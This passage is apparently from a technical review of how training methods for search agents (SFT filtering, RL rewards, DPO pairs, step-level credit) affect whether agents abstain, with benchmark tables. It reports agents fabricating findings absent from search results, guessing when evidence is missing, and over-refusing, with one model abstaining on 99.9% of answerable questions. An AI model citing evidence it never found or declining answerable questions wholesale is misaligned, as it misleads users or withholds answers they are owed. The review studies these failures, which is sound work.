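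Suppose a teacher makes 100 attempts at questions whose evidence is missing from the search index. It abstains in 60 and guesses in 40, and four of the guesses are right. The filter keeps those four, so the student trains only on lucky guesses for these questions, even though abstaining was usually the better choice.

SFT can make abstention less likely even though it never marks abstention as wrong. Each example raises the probability of giving an answer once the search is over. The probabilities of all continuations sum to one, so the combined probability of the others, including abstention, has to fall.

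It also makes sense to drop many trajectories in which the teacher reports finding no answer. If the teacher could have found the evidence, it gave up too soon, and a student that copied it would do the same. Developers cannot distinguish these cases from justified abstentions using the reference answer alone. They need to know whether the agent could have found the evidence, which is feasible to determine with a fixed document collection but hard on the live web.

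### Fine-tuning with and without abstentions

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of returning abstentions to the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 successful trajectories from GPT-OSS-120B, then tried mixes in which 10% to 30% of the trajectories ended in abstention. The instructions allowed every fine-tuned model to answer "not enough information". The table shows results on three benchmarks whose questions require several facts from Wikipedia. All the test questions have answers.

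| Abstentions in the training data | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 10.7% | 38.8% |

Without training examples of abstaining, the student never abstained. When 10% of the examples showed abstaining, it abstained on 10.9% of questions, and its wrong answers fell by 10.4 percentage points while its correct answers fell by only half a point. Zhang and colleagues count this method as a failure because adding more of these examples did not raise the abstention rate much further. That seems harsh for a change that takes so little effort.

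A better criticism is that the student rarely abstained where it most needed to. With 10% abstentions in training, it abstained on 22.8% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it answered 51.2% correctly, but on only 5.8% in the harder MuSiQue, where it answered 37.1% correctly.

Zhang and colleagues give no abstention rate for the model before fine-tuning, so the 0% alone does not show a loss. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) reports results for the same model without fine-tuning, which imply that it abstained on about 30% of ordinary questions. The prompt and search setup were different, but the comparison suggests that fine-tuning on successes removed the model's existing tendency to abstain.

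### Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also mixed unanswerable questions, for which abstaining is the correct response, into the reinforcement learning data. Some students started from the untrained model, while others had first trained on the 5,000 successful trajectories. The test questions again all had answers.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Without SFT: correct | Without SFT: abstained | After SFT: correct | After SFT: abstained |
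|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |

With 30% unanswerable questions, the student without SFT abstained on 52.2% of test questions, and the student with SFT abstained on 1.8%. The earlier SFT is the only planned difference between the two students, so it probably caused the gap, but it could have done so in two ways.

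SFT on successes may have made abstention too rare for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with 16 attempts per question. On an unanswerable question every answer scores 0, so the student learns nothing about abstaining unless at least one attempt abstains. If it abstains in 5% of attempts, 56% of the groups of 16 contain an abstention, compared with only 1.6% if it abstains in 0.1% of attempts.

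SFT also made the student better at answering. When 30% of the questions are unanswerable, a student that always abstains earns an average reward of 0.3. One that always answers earns 0.7 times its accuracy on the answerable questions, which is less than 0.3 if that accuracy is below 43%. The fine-tuned student scored 53% on the test questions, so the reward gave it little incentive to abstain everywhere. The untrained model probably started well below 43%. Adding abstentions to the fine-tuning data before the same reinforcement learning would help separate the two explanations, but the study includes no such run.

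The 1.8% abstention rate may not be a failure either, because it was measured only on answerable questions. A student that had learned to abstain only on unanswerable questions would rarely abstain on this test, and this student gave more correct answers than any other in the table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it ignored the unanswerable questions, but they don't report abstention rates for them.

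The student could still learn to abstain after SFT. When the researchers gave it a reward of 0.2 for abstaining on any question, it abstained on 23.9% of the test questions.

### When every training question has an answer

Yang and colleagues measured how often models abstained, before and after reinforcement learning, on questions where abstaining was the right response. They deleted the passages that answered each question from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, then searched repeatedly for any they had missed. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions when its prompt allowed it to.

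They then trained the model on questions that all had answers, with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 for anything else. Within 100 steps, abstention on questions with deleted evidence fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs. In similar tests on other models, it fell from 36.3% to 5.2% for a smaller Qwen model, and from an already low 5.0% to 2.8% for Llama 3.1.

Under this reward, an abstention and a wrong answer both score 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average. When one attempt in a group guesses correctly, GRPO makes the abstentions in that group less likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore train directly against abstaining, whereas SFT on successful trajectories just omits examples of it.

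The evidence is also stronger for reinforcement learning than for SFT. Yang and colleagues compared the same model before and after training and repeated the experiment. The 0% that Zhang and colleagues found after SFT comes from one model that they did not measure before training, and the questions they used had answers.

Reinforcement learning mostly removed general caution. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so before training, Qwen2.5-7B also abstained on many questions it might have answered.

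Whether an agent abstains also depends on its prompt. Search-R1, an agent trained with exact-match rewards, abstained on 0.2% of questions whose evidence had been deleted when it used its own prompt, which does not mention abstaining. With a prompt that allowed abstaining, it abstained on 36.6% of those questions, and on 30.2% when the evidence was present. The student models that Yang and colleagues trained under such a prompt lost the tendency to abstain even though the prompt still allowed it. Training may therefore suppress abstention mainly under the prompt used in training.

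### When an answer is worth the risk

EchoSpec, the training method that Yang and colleagues propose, makes wrong answers cost something. In its basic form, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, which means

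p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, and the threshold is 50%. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. With λ = 0, as in exact-match training, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making.

Suppose the agent has narrowed the location of Signe's school to three equally likely towns. A guess has an expected reward of 1/3 − (2/3 × 0.25), or about 0.17, when λ is 0.25. When λ is 1, the expected reward is −1/3, so the agent should abstain.

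Yang and colleagues trained with λ = 0.1, which gives a threshold of 9%. They also cut the reward for a correct answer to 0.25 if the agent had not retrieved the passage that establishes it. This raises the threshold for such answers to 0.1/0.35, or 29%, which encourages the agent to keep searching or abstain. In one pair of runs, removing the penalty for wrong answers lowered the abstention rate from 39.6% to 20.6% when the evidence had been deleted.

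Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The fixed reward of 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues tried therefore sets the same threshold as λ = 0.25.

Their own method, AWA-RL, varies the reward by question. They first estimate p̂, the share of attempts at the question that the model gets right, and treat anything below 5% as 5%. The base reward for abstaining is

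r(q) = 1 − p̂^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question that the model solves 5% of the time, 0.24 on one it solves 25% of the time and 0.04 on one it solves 80% of the time. Smaller values of γ lower the reward and encourage the agent to keep trying. A second adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected across a batch of questions and raises it when the model abstains less.

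The table shows results after SFT on successes. Precision is the share of the student's answers that are correct, leaving out abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 74.7% |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 73.8% |
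| Adaptive, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 26.6% | 66.4% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |

With γ = 0.2, the student gave 2.3 points fewer correct answers and 15.7 points fewer wrong ones than the student with no reward for abstaining. Under the λ scoring rule, this is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 15% of the credit for a correct one. The fairest comparison is between the adaptive student with γ = 0.25 and the student with a fixed reward of 0.2, because they abstained about equally often. The adaptive student answered 2.1 points more of the questions correctly, so adjusting the reward to each question seems to help modestly.

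The habit of abstaining may not carry over to other settings. Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL model with its own prompt, and it abstained on none of the questions with deleted evidence. The limit was four searches, and on one of their two test sets about 60% of its attempts ended with a request for a fifth. With eight searches, it still abstained on at most 0.6% of these questions. It abstained on about 1% or fewer of ordinary questions, compared with 19.2% in the table. The released weights may come from a different run, or the habit may depend on conditions such as the 20 turns that AWA-RL allowed in training.

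### How agents behaved in 2026

Recent general-purpose models also abstain too rarely when they search. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 889 questions with no proper answer. Some contain a false premise, like asking where Marit Oldervik's brother worked if she had no brother. Others are about something nobody knows or leave out information needed to identify the answer. The flaw is at the start, middle or end of a chain of otherwise valid facts. A response counts as correct only if the model declines to answer, or asks for clarification, for the right reason.

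The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, did this on 42.9% of the questions, compared with 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 usually answered as though the question were valid. On 54.8% of the questions, Qwen3.6-27B used up its eight searches without giving a final response.

When the models declined to answer, they gave the right reason at least 84.7% of the time, so they seem to have more trouble deciding to stop than explaining why. All ten did best on questions with false premises, which a search can contradict directly, and worst on questions with missing information, where none exceeded 11.6%.

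Access to search can also cause these failures. Nine of the ten models did worse with search than without it, with no retraining in between. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 39.6% to 26.8%. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect in nine models. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions by about 13 points and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by about 7. One small model, Hermes 3, accounts for much of that drop, and the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

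Search tools may contribute to agents' failure to say they found no answer by returning their closest matches even when they have nothing relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what happens if the tool instead reports that it found no reliable results. They used 557 questions from two datasets and deleted the passages that answered them. The table averages the abstention rates on the two datasets. In the middle column, the tool behaved normally but the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" if the results did not support an answer.

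| Agent | Normal search tool | Instruction in the system prompt | Tool reports no reliable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% |

The two Qwen models readily abstained when the tool showed that the search had failed, so many of their wrong answers came from mistaking irrelevant passages for evidence. As one would expect after exact-match training, Search-R1 searched more when the tool reported nothing, then answered anyway. In 72% of the wrong attempts, its reasoning mentioned a finding that never appeared in the results.

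Opus 5.5 also kept answering when the tool reported no results, but it was right much more often. It answered about 45% of the questions correctly from memory and about 47% wrongly. By the threshold rule, guessing at those rates raises the expected score unless the penalty for a wrong answer is about as large as the reward for a correct one. Search-R1 was right about 5% of the time, so guessing raises its expected score only if λ is below about 0.05. These questions concern facts from Wikipedia that a large model may well have memorized. Memory would probably help Opus less on obscure questions like those in BrowseComp.

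### The risk of abstaining too often

The main objection to rewarding abstention is that an agent can learn to abstain without learning to search. Researchers call the result over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues started from the untrained model and gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model abstained on 99.9% of the test questions and answered none correctly. By the threshold rule, such a small reward should favour abstaining only when the chance of being right is below 5%. The same model trained without the reward answered 49.3% correctly.

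Yang and colleagues identify a likely cause in standard GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation after subtracting the average. Suppose a group of G attempts contains k abstentions and no correct answers. Training then gives the two kinds of attempt these weights:

abstentions: +√((G − k) / k)

wrong answers: −√(k / (G − k))

The penalty λ for a wrong answer cancels out. In a group of 16 attempts with four abstentions and 12 wrong answers, each abstention gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether λ is 0.05 or 5. A student that cannot yet search well produces many such groups with no correct answer, where a tiny reward for abstaining has the same effect as a large one.

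Zhang and colleagues normalised their rewards this way, so the same effect may explain the collapse they saw. When Yang and colleagues used standard GRPO with λ = 0.1, abstention on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation let the size of the penalty matter again.

A small fixed reward does not always cause a collapse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 0.1 for abstaining when they trained two models to answer without search. The share of unanswerable questions that one of them, Qwen3-4B, declined in one test rose from 53.9% to 96.5%. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of answerable trivia questions, rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its wrong answers there fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. It could answer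 a third of the trivia questions at the start, so it could already get more reward by answering than by always abstaining. The search agents that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned beforehand did not collapse under fixed rewards either.

Search tools that report failure can also make agents abstain too often. Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions no longer had supporting evidence, but a real tool has to estimate this. With Qwen3-32B as the agent on HotpotQA, the most sensitive detector they tried, a language model that judged each passage, reported a failed search at least once on 74% of the unanswerable questions and 34% of the answerable ones. The agent's accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 32% to 24%.

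Yang and colleagues limit the problem by selecting which abstentions to teach. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune the student on 3,582 trajectories, including 246 from questions with deleted evidence. In those 246, the agent had to search at least three times before abstaining. The trajectories are still filtered for success, but the set includes questions for which "not found" is the right answer.

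After this fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 abstained on 24.7% of test questions with deleted evidence, up from 5.0%. Reinforcement learning with the penalty for wrong answers raised the rate to 52.5%, compared with 25.0% when the evidence was present. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, which ended at 37.6% with the evidence deleted and 27.8% with it present.

The Llama student abstained on about a third of ordinary questions. Another Llama student, trained with exact-match rewards, answered 19.6% of that third correctly. Abstaining on all of these questions therefore scores better than answering them only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least a quarter of the reward for a correct one.

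## Whether preference pairs restore what the filter removed

The success filter discards failed searches, and preference pairs bring some of them back as examples to avoid. A student trained on a pair in which one search ends at Brennvik and the other in the wrong town can learn something from both. How much this makes up for the filter depends on which failures are paired and which of their steps the training discourages.

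### The DPO loss

For a question q with a better trajectory τ⁺ and a worse one τ⁻, the DPO loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −log σ(β [Δ_θ(τ⁺) − Δ_θ(τ⁻)]), where Δ_θ(τ) = log π_θ(τ|q) − log π_ref(τ|q)

π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it, usually from the end of SFT. Δ_θ(τ) therefore measures how much more or less probable DPO has made a trajectory. The difference in square brackets is the margin, which is positive when the better trajectory has gained on the worse one. The constant β sets how much a given margin counts. The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

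At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and σ is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of τ⁺ by 5 and lowers that of τ⁻ by 15. The margin is now 20, σ is 0.88, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. Each step of training moves the model in the direction

−∇L_DPO = β σ(−β × margin) [∇ log π_θ(τ⁺|q) − ∇ log π_θ(τ⁻|q)]

The τ⁺ term is the ordinary SFT update on a success. The τ⁻ term, which SFT lacks, pushes the model away from the failure. The factor in front shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already separates well have less influence.

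Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two trajectories, both can become less probable as long as the worse one falls further. *MiroThinker* adds an SFT loss on the better trajectory, which helps keep that trajectory's probability from falling.

### How developers build pairs

*Trial and Error* (2024) introduced Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), an early use of preference pairs to train agents. The student first imitates an expert's successes, then attempts the tasks itself. Each failure forms a pair with the expert's success on the same task. The student trains on these pairs with a DPO-style loss, then collects new failures and repeats the process. In Lan and colleagues' WebShop comparison, ETO did worse than training only on successes.

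In an ETO pair, one trajectory comes from the expert and the other from the student, so they differ in writing style as well as quality, and the student may learn the style. *MiroThinker* draws both trajectories from the fine-tuned model. It ranks them by whether the answer is correct and sets no rules about the number of steps, plan length or reasoning structure, because it found that such rules introduce biases and don't suit every kind of task. However, only the preferred trajectory must include explicit planning, so the student may learn to plan visibly whether or not planning led to the correct answer.

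In *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model attempts each question several times, and a language model scores the attempts for logical consistency and overall quality as well as factual correctness. The researchers pair each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and keep a pair only if the preferred attempt has a higher score. This produced about 21,000 pairs.

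### What OffSeeker gained

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter OffSeeker model before and after DPO. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and the other benchmarks also require research or difficult reasoning.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6% | 51.5% |
| BrowseComp | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7% | 13.8% |
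| xbench-DeepSearch | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0% | 61.7% |

The individual gains are small. The version of GAIA used here has 103 questions, so the largest gain is four questions. But if DPO made no difference, all six scores would rise by chance only about one time in 64. DPO also raised both scores that Zhou and colleagues report for their 4- and 14-billion-parameter models, although the smaller model gained only 0.4 points on BrowseComp-ZH.

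*MiroThinker* does not report the effect of its DPO stage separately. It compares the fine-tuned model only with the one that has been through both DPO and reinforcement learning, which scored 8 to 10 points higher on average. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a successor that includes a small model that also receives guidance from a stronger model's preferences. The paper reports that this worked better than standard DPO but gives no scores for either.

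OffSeeker's gains could come partly from extra training. The preferred trajectories are the model's own best attempts, and more SFT on those alone might have helped, but Zhou and colleagues did not train a student this way. The amount of extra training is also unclear, because they describe one pass through the pairs in batches of 512, which would take about 41 steps, but took the final model from step 200.

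In *When and What to Teach* (2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues ran a test closer to the missing one. A 3-billion-parameter student attempted a series of tasks on simulated websites. When it failed, GPT-4o attempted the same task, and if GPT-4o succeeded, the student trained on the result before moving on. One student imitated GPT-4o's successes, while others trained on pairs that matched GPT-4o's success with their own failure on the same task. SimPO (2024) is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response and needs no frozen copy of the model.

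| Training after a failure | MiniWoB, tasks solved out of 125 | TimeWarp, tasks solved out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's success | 29 | 17 |
| DPO on the pair | 37.5 | 41 |
| SimPO on the pair | 44.5 | 50 |

The student trained to imitate the successes barely improved, even though it received more updates than the students trained on pairs, so the contrast with failures clearly mattered here. But these tasks are much shorter than research questions. GPT-4o's successes on MiniWoB averaged about three turns. In Ko and colleagues' WebShop experiment, DPO after SFT did not raise the success rate. The contrast may therefore explain OffSeeker's gains, but settling the question would require giving a student more SFT on the preferred trajectories.

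### Pairing is another filter

A pair based on correctness needs at least one success and one failure on the same question. If a model with solve rate s makes K independent attempts, the probability of getting both is

1 − s^K − (1 − s)^K

The probability is the same for a question the model solves 5% of the time as for one it solves 95% of the time.

| Attempts per question | Solve rate 5% or 95% | Solve rate 20% or 80% | Solve rate 50% |
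|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 58.9% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

Pairing favours questions of medium difficulty rather than the easy ones that the success filter favours. *SlimSearcher*'s rule selects questions in the same way, with four attempts each, and it cut the hard share from 20% to 7.1% in the earlier example of 1,000 questions. Using every possible pair does not correct this, because a question with K attempts and solve rate s yields K(K − 1)s(1 − s) pairs on average. With four attempts, that is 3 pairs at a solve rate of 50% and 0.57 at 5%. The solve rate here is that of the model that generates the pairs. In *MiroThinker* and *OffSeeker* that model is the student, so a question that is merely difficult for the teacher may yield no pairs.

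OffSeeker's scoring avoids part of this problem because it can rank one wrong attempt above another. That keeps unsolved questions in the data but makes the pairs depend on how a language model scores the search. ETO pairs a failure by the student with a success by the expert, so it can cover questions the student never solves, but not those the expert fails. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs on MiniWoB, 41 of 87 calls to GPT-4o produced no usable success and therefore no pair.

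Length limits can also remove hard questions. Zhou and colleagues allowed 128,000 tokens per trajectory during SFT but only 48,000 during DPO. Longer searches had to be truncated or excluded from DPO, and the hardest questions tend to need the longest searches.

Pairs can also strengthen inherited habits. In the earlier example with strategies A and B, B makes up 20% of attempts. If the two success rates hold on every question, B makes up 11% of the preferred trajectories and 30% of the rejected ones. SFT on successes would make B rarer by leaving it out, whereas DPO trains against it. This fits Ko and colleagues' finding that DPO reduced the number of different successful routes.

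The preference pairs also leave out some endings. Both versions of *MiroThinker* require a rejected trajectory to give a valid final answer, and they remove truncated and repetitive trajectories. An abstention can't be the rejected trajectory because it gives no answer, and it can't be the preferred one because it isn't correct. Searches that run out of turns are excluded because they also give no answer. The student learns to prefer a right answer to a wrong one, but no pair teaches it to prefer "I could not find it" to a wrong answer, or to avoid searching until it runs out of turns.

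If abstentions counted as failures, DPO would train directly against them, as exact-match rewards do in reinforcement learning. Excluding them at least avoids this. A developer who wanted to restore abstention could delete the evidence for some questions and mark abstaining as better than guessing. *MiroThinker-1.7* instead tries to avoid abstention at inference time. When a search runs out of turns without an answer, the agent starts again from the question, up to five times, and on its last attempt it falls back on the best answer it has found.

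### Penalties on good steps

DPO lowers the probability of the rejected trajectory as a whole. If the agent finds Marit Oldervik and her sister but then names Marit's birthplace instead of her sister's, training discourages both the query about the moss and the wrong answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes this kind of training as coarse supervision for long tasks.

The problem disappears for any steps the two trajectories share word for word, because their terms cancel in the margin. Independent attempts rarely share more than the question, but developers can create a shared beginning by branching from one search. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) restores an agent to an earlier state, lets it continue in different ways and uses the final outcomes to decide which choice was better. The loss includes only the turns where the continuations diverge. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) mixes branched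 pairs, where it trains only on the first few turns after the split, with pairs of whole trajectories. Ko and colleagues' method also compares actions from the same point.

Standard GRPO has the same fault as DPO on whole trajectories. It gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that token. Two methods for search agents vary the advantage from step to step.

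*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents Step Advantage Policy Optimization (SAPO), which gives a step credit for bringing the agent closer to the answer. For each training question, the researchers build a graph of the relevant people, places and things. An item d links from the answer is worth 2^(−d). A step earns the value of each item that the agent retrieves for the first time in that step, or has already retrieved and now mentions for the first time in its reasoning.

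Suppose the graph for the botanist question links the moss to Marit, Marit to Signe and Signe to Brennvik. Brennvik is worth 1, Signe 0.5, Marit 0.25 and the moss 0.125. A search that turns up an obituary naming Marit and Signe for the first time earns 0.75, and one that turns up only the whaler's cook earns nothing. SAPO rescales these rewards within each trajectory to a score gₜ between −1 and 1, then sets the advantage of step t to

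Aₜ = A + λ|A|gₜ

A is the trajectory's ordinary advantage, based mainly on its final answer, and λ is 0.5. In a failed trajectory with A = −1, the best possible step gets −0.5 and the worst gets −1.5, so even the best step is penalized, but only a third as much as the worst.

The table compares SAPO with GRPO for two sizes of model.

| Model and training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
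|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, GRPO | 4.3% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, SAPO | 4.9% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 52.4% |
| 30 billion parameters, GRPO | 14.9% | 33.2% | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| 30 billion parameters, SAPO | 42.8% | 45.7% | 75.0% | 70.9% |

The smaller model improved only slightly, while the larger one nearly tripled its BrowseComp score. A jump that large on one benchmark needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The method also depends on accurate graphs. When Liu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the graph data, the smaller model's BrowseComp-ZH score fell to between 17.9% and 19.0%, below GRPO's. The score was even lower with only one of the two kinds of credit, retrieval or mention.

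Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization (SSPO), from Wu and colleagues, changes the advantages only in trajectories with wrong answers. The researchers first collect short pieces of evidence for each question, about five on average. They then give a copy of the model this evidence and the wrong answer, and compute how probable it finds each step the student took. For the usual failed trajectory, with a negative advantage, the penalty on a step is multiplied by

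w = min(P_student / P_informed, 1 + ε)

P_student and P_informed are the probabilities of the whole step without and with the extra information, and ε limits how far a penalty can grow. If the informed copy assigns a step twice the probability that the student does, the penalty halves. Because a step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, small differences per token compound. If every token in a 200-token step becomes 1% more probable, the step keeps 14% of its penalty.

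Wu and colleagues use the informed copy to adjust penalties because imitating it works poorly. With the evidence in its prompt, the model answered 82% of a sample of questions correctly instead of 46%, but it took only 3.5 turns instead of 17.7. Training the student to imitate this copy shortened the student's searches and lowered its score on a BrowseComp subset to 11.8%, compared with 12.8% for GRPO and 14.5% for SSPO. Adjusting penalties by token instead of by step also gave a score of 11.8%, so adjusting them by step seems important.

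After 100 training steps, SSPO averaged 46.0% across the BrowseComp, GAIA and FRAMES benchmarks, compared with 43.6% for GRPO and 41.2% before reinforcement learning. It also beat GRPO trained for twice as long, though each SSPO step took about 5% more computation. Steps with lighter penalties tended to check a single fact, while in steps with heavier penalties the agent often sent several broad queries at once.

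Neither method recovers questions that the student never solves, because both only rescale A, which is zero for those questions. Step-level credit makes better use of failures on questions the student sometimes gets right, which are the same questions that supply correctness pairs.

### When length stands in for quality

Failed searches also tend to be longer, nearly twice as long in OpenResearcher's data. A trajectory's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long trajectory can change the margin a lot even if each token's log-probability changes very little.

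Suppose the preferred trajectory has 10,000 tokens written by the agent and the rejected one has 20,000. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.001, the preferred trajectory loses 10 and the rejected one loses 20. The margin rises from 0 to 10, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the model has learned nothing about which search was better. A long failure also contains more decisions to keep searching, so training against it may teach the agent to stop too soon.

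The direction of the bias depends on whether the preferred or the rejected side is longer. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) trains assistants that use tools in conversation, and its rejected dialogues are always shorter for one type of task and always longer for another. It reports that this imbalance biases training towards the preferred side for one type and towards the rejected side for the other. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) reports that the bias grows with the difference in length, and corrects for it by normalising the weights on the turns.

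A simpler remedy is to divide each trajectory's log-probability change by its number of tokens, as *Limite 1B* (2026) does for a small language model. In the example, both averages fall by 0.001 and the margin stays at zero. Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger, and *Limite 1B* sets it to 5.

Normalising by length doesn't always help. *SimPO* found that it significantly improved DPO in only one of the settings tested, where the data had a strong length bias. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that it hurt a related method on two chat benchmarks, partly because it weakens the effective β. Research searches resemble the setting where it helped, since failed searches are consistently longer than successful ones.

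Length causes a related distortion in reinforcement learning. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines methods that average rewards over turns instead of trajectories. If half the attempts fail and the failures are 1.87 times as long, as in OpenResearcher's data, failures supply 65% of the turns. Normalising over turns then gives each turn in a success an advantage of +1.37 and each turn in a failure −0.73, instead of +1 and −1.

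Zhang and colleagues' method addresses length by trimming. The student trains on at most three or four turns from the success and the same number from the failure, and the loss uses the average log-probability per turn. The method keeps the turns from GPT-4o's success to which the student assigns the lowest probability, because the student has the most to learn from them. It also keeps the turns from the student's failure to which the student assigns the highest probability, because those are the ones it is most likely to repeat.

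Both students compared below trained with DPO and skipped tasks that GPT-4o seemed unlikely to solve. Computation is in petaFLOPs (quadrillions of arithmetic operations).

| Benchmark | Solved with full trajectories | Solved with trimmed ones | Computation, full | Computation, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 38.0 of 125 | 40.5 of 125 | 14.4 | 8.5 |
| TimeWarp | 39.5 of 150 | 39.0 of 150 | 59.0 | 20.4 |

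Trimming cut computation by 41% to 65% with little effect on success. On MiniWoB, most of the reduction came from trimming failures, which cut computation by 36% on its own, compared with 8% for trimming only successes.

However, the rule for failures does not check whether a turn did any harm. A student that has learned to begin with the moss will find that query highly probable, so the rule could penalize it just because the search later went wrong. Keeping four turns also leaves out very little of a three-turn web task but nearly all of a research search with 70 tool calls. For searches that long, developers would probably need to choose turns by their effect on the outcome, as the branching methods do.
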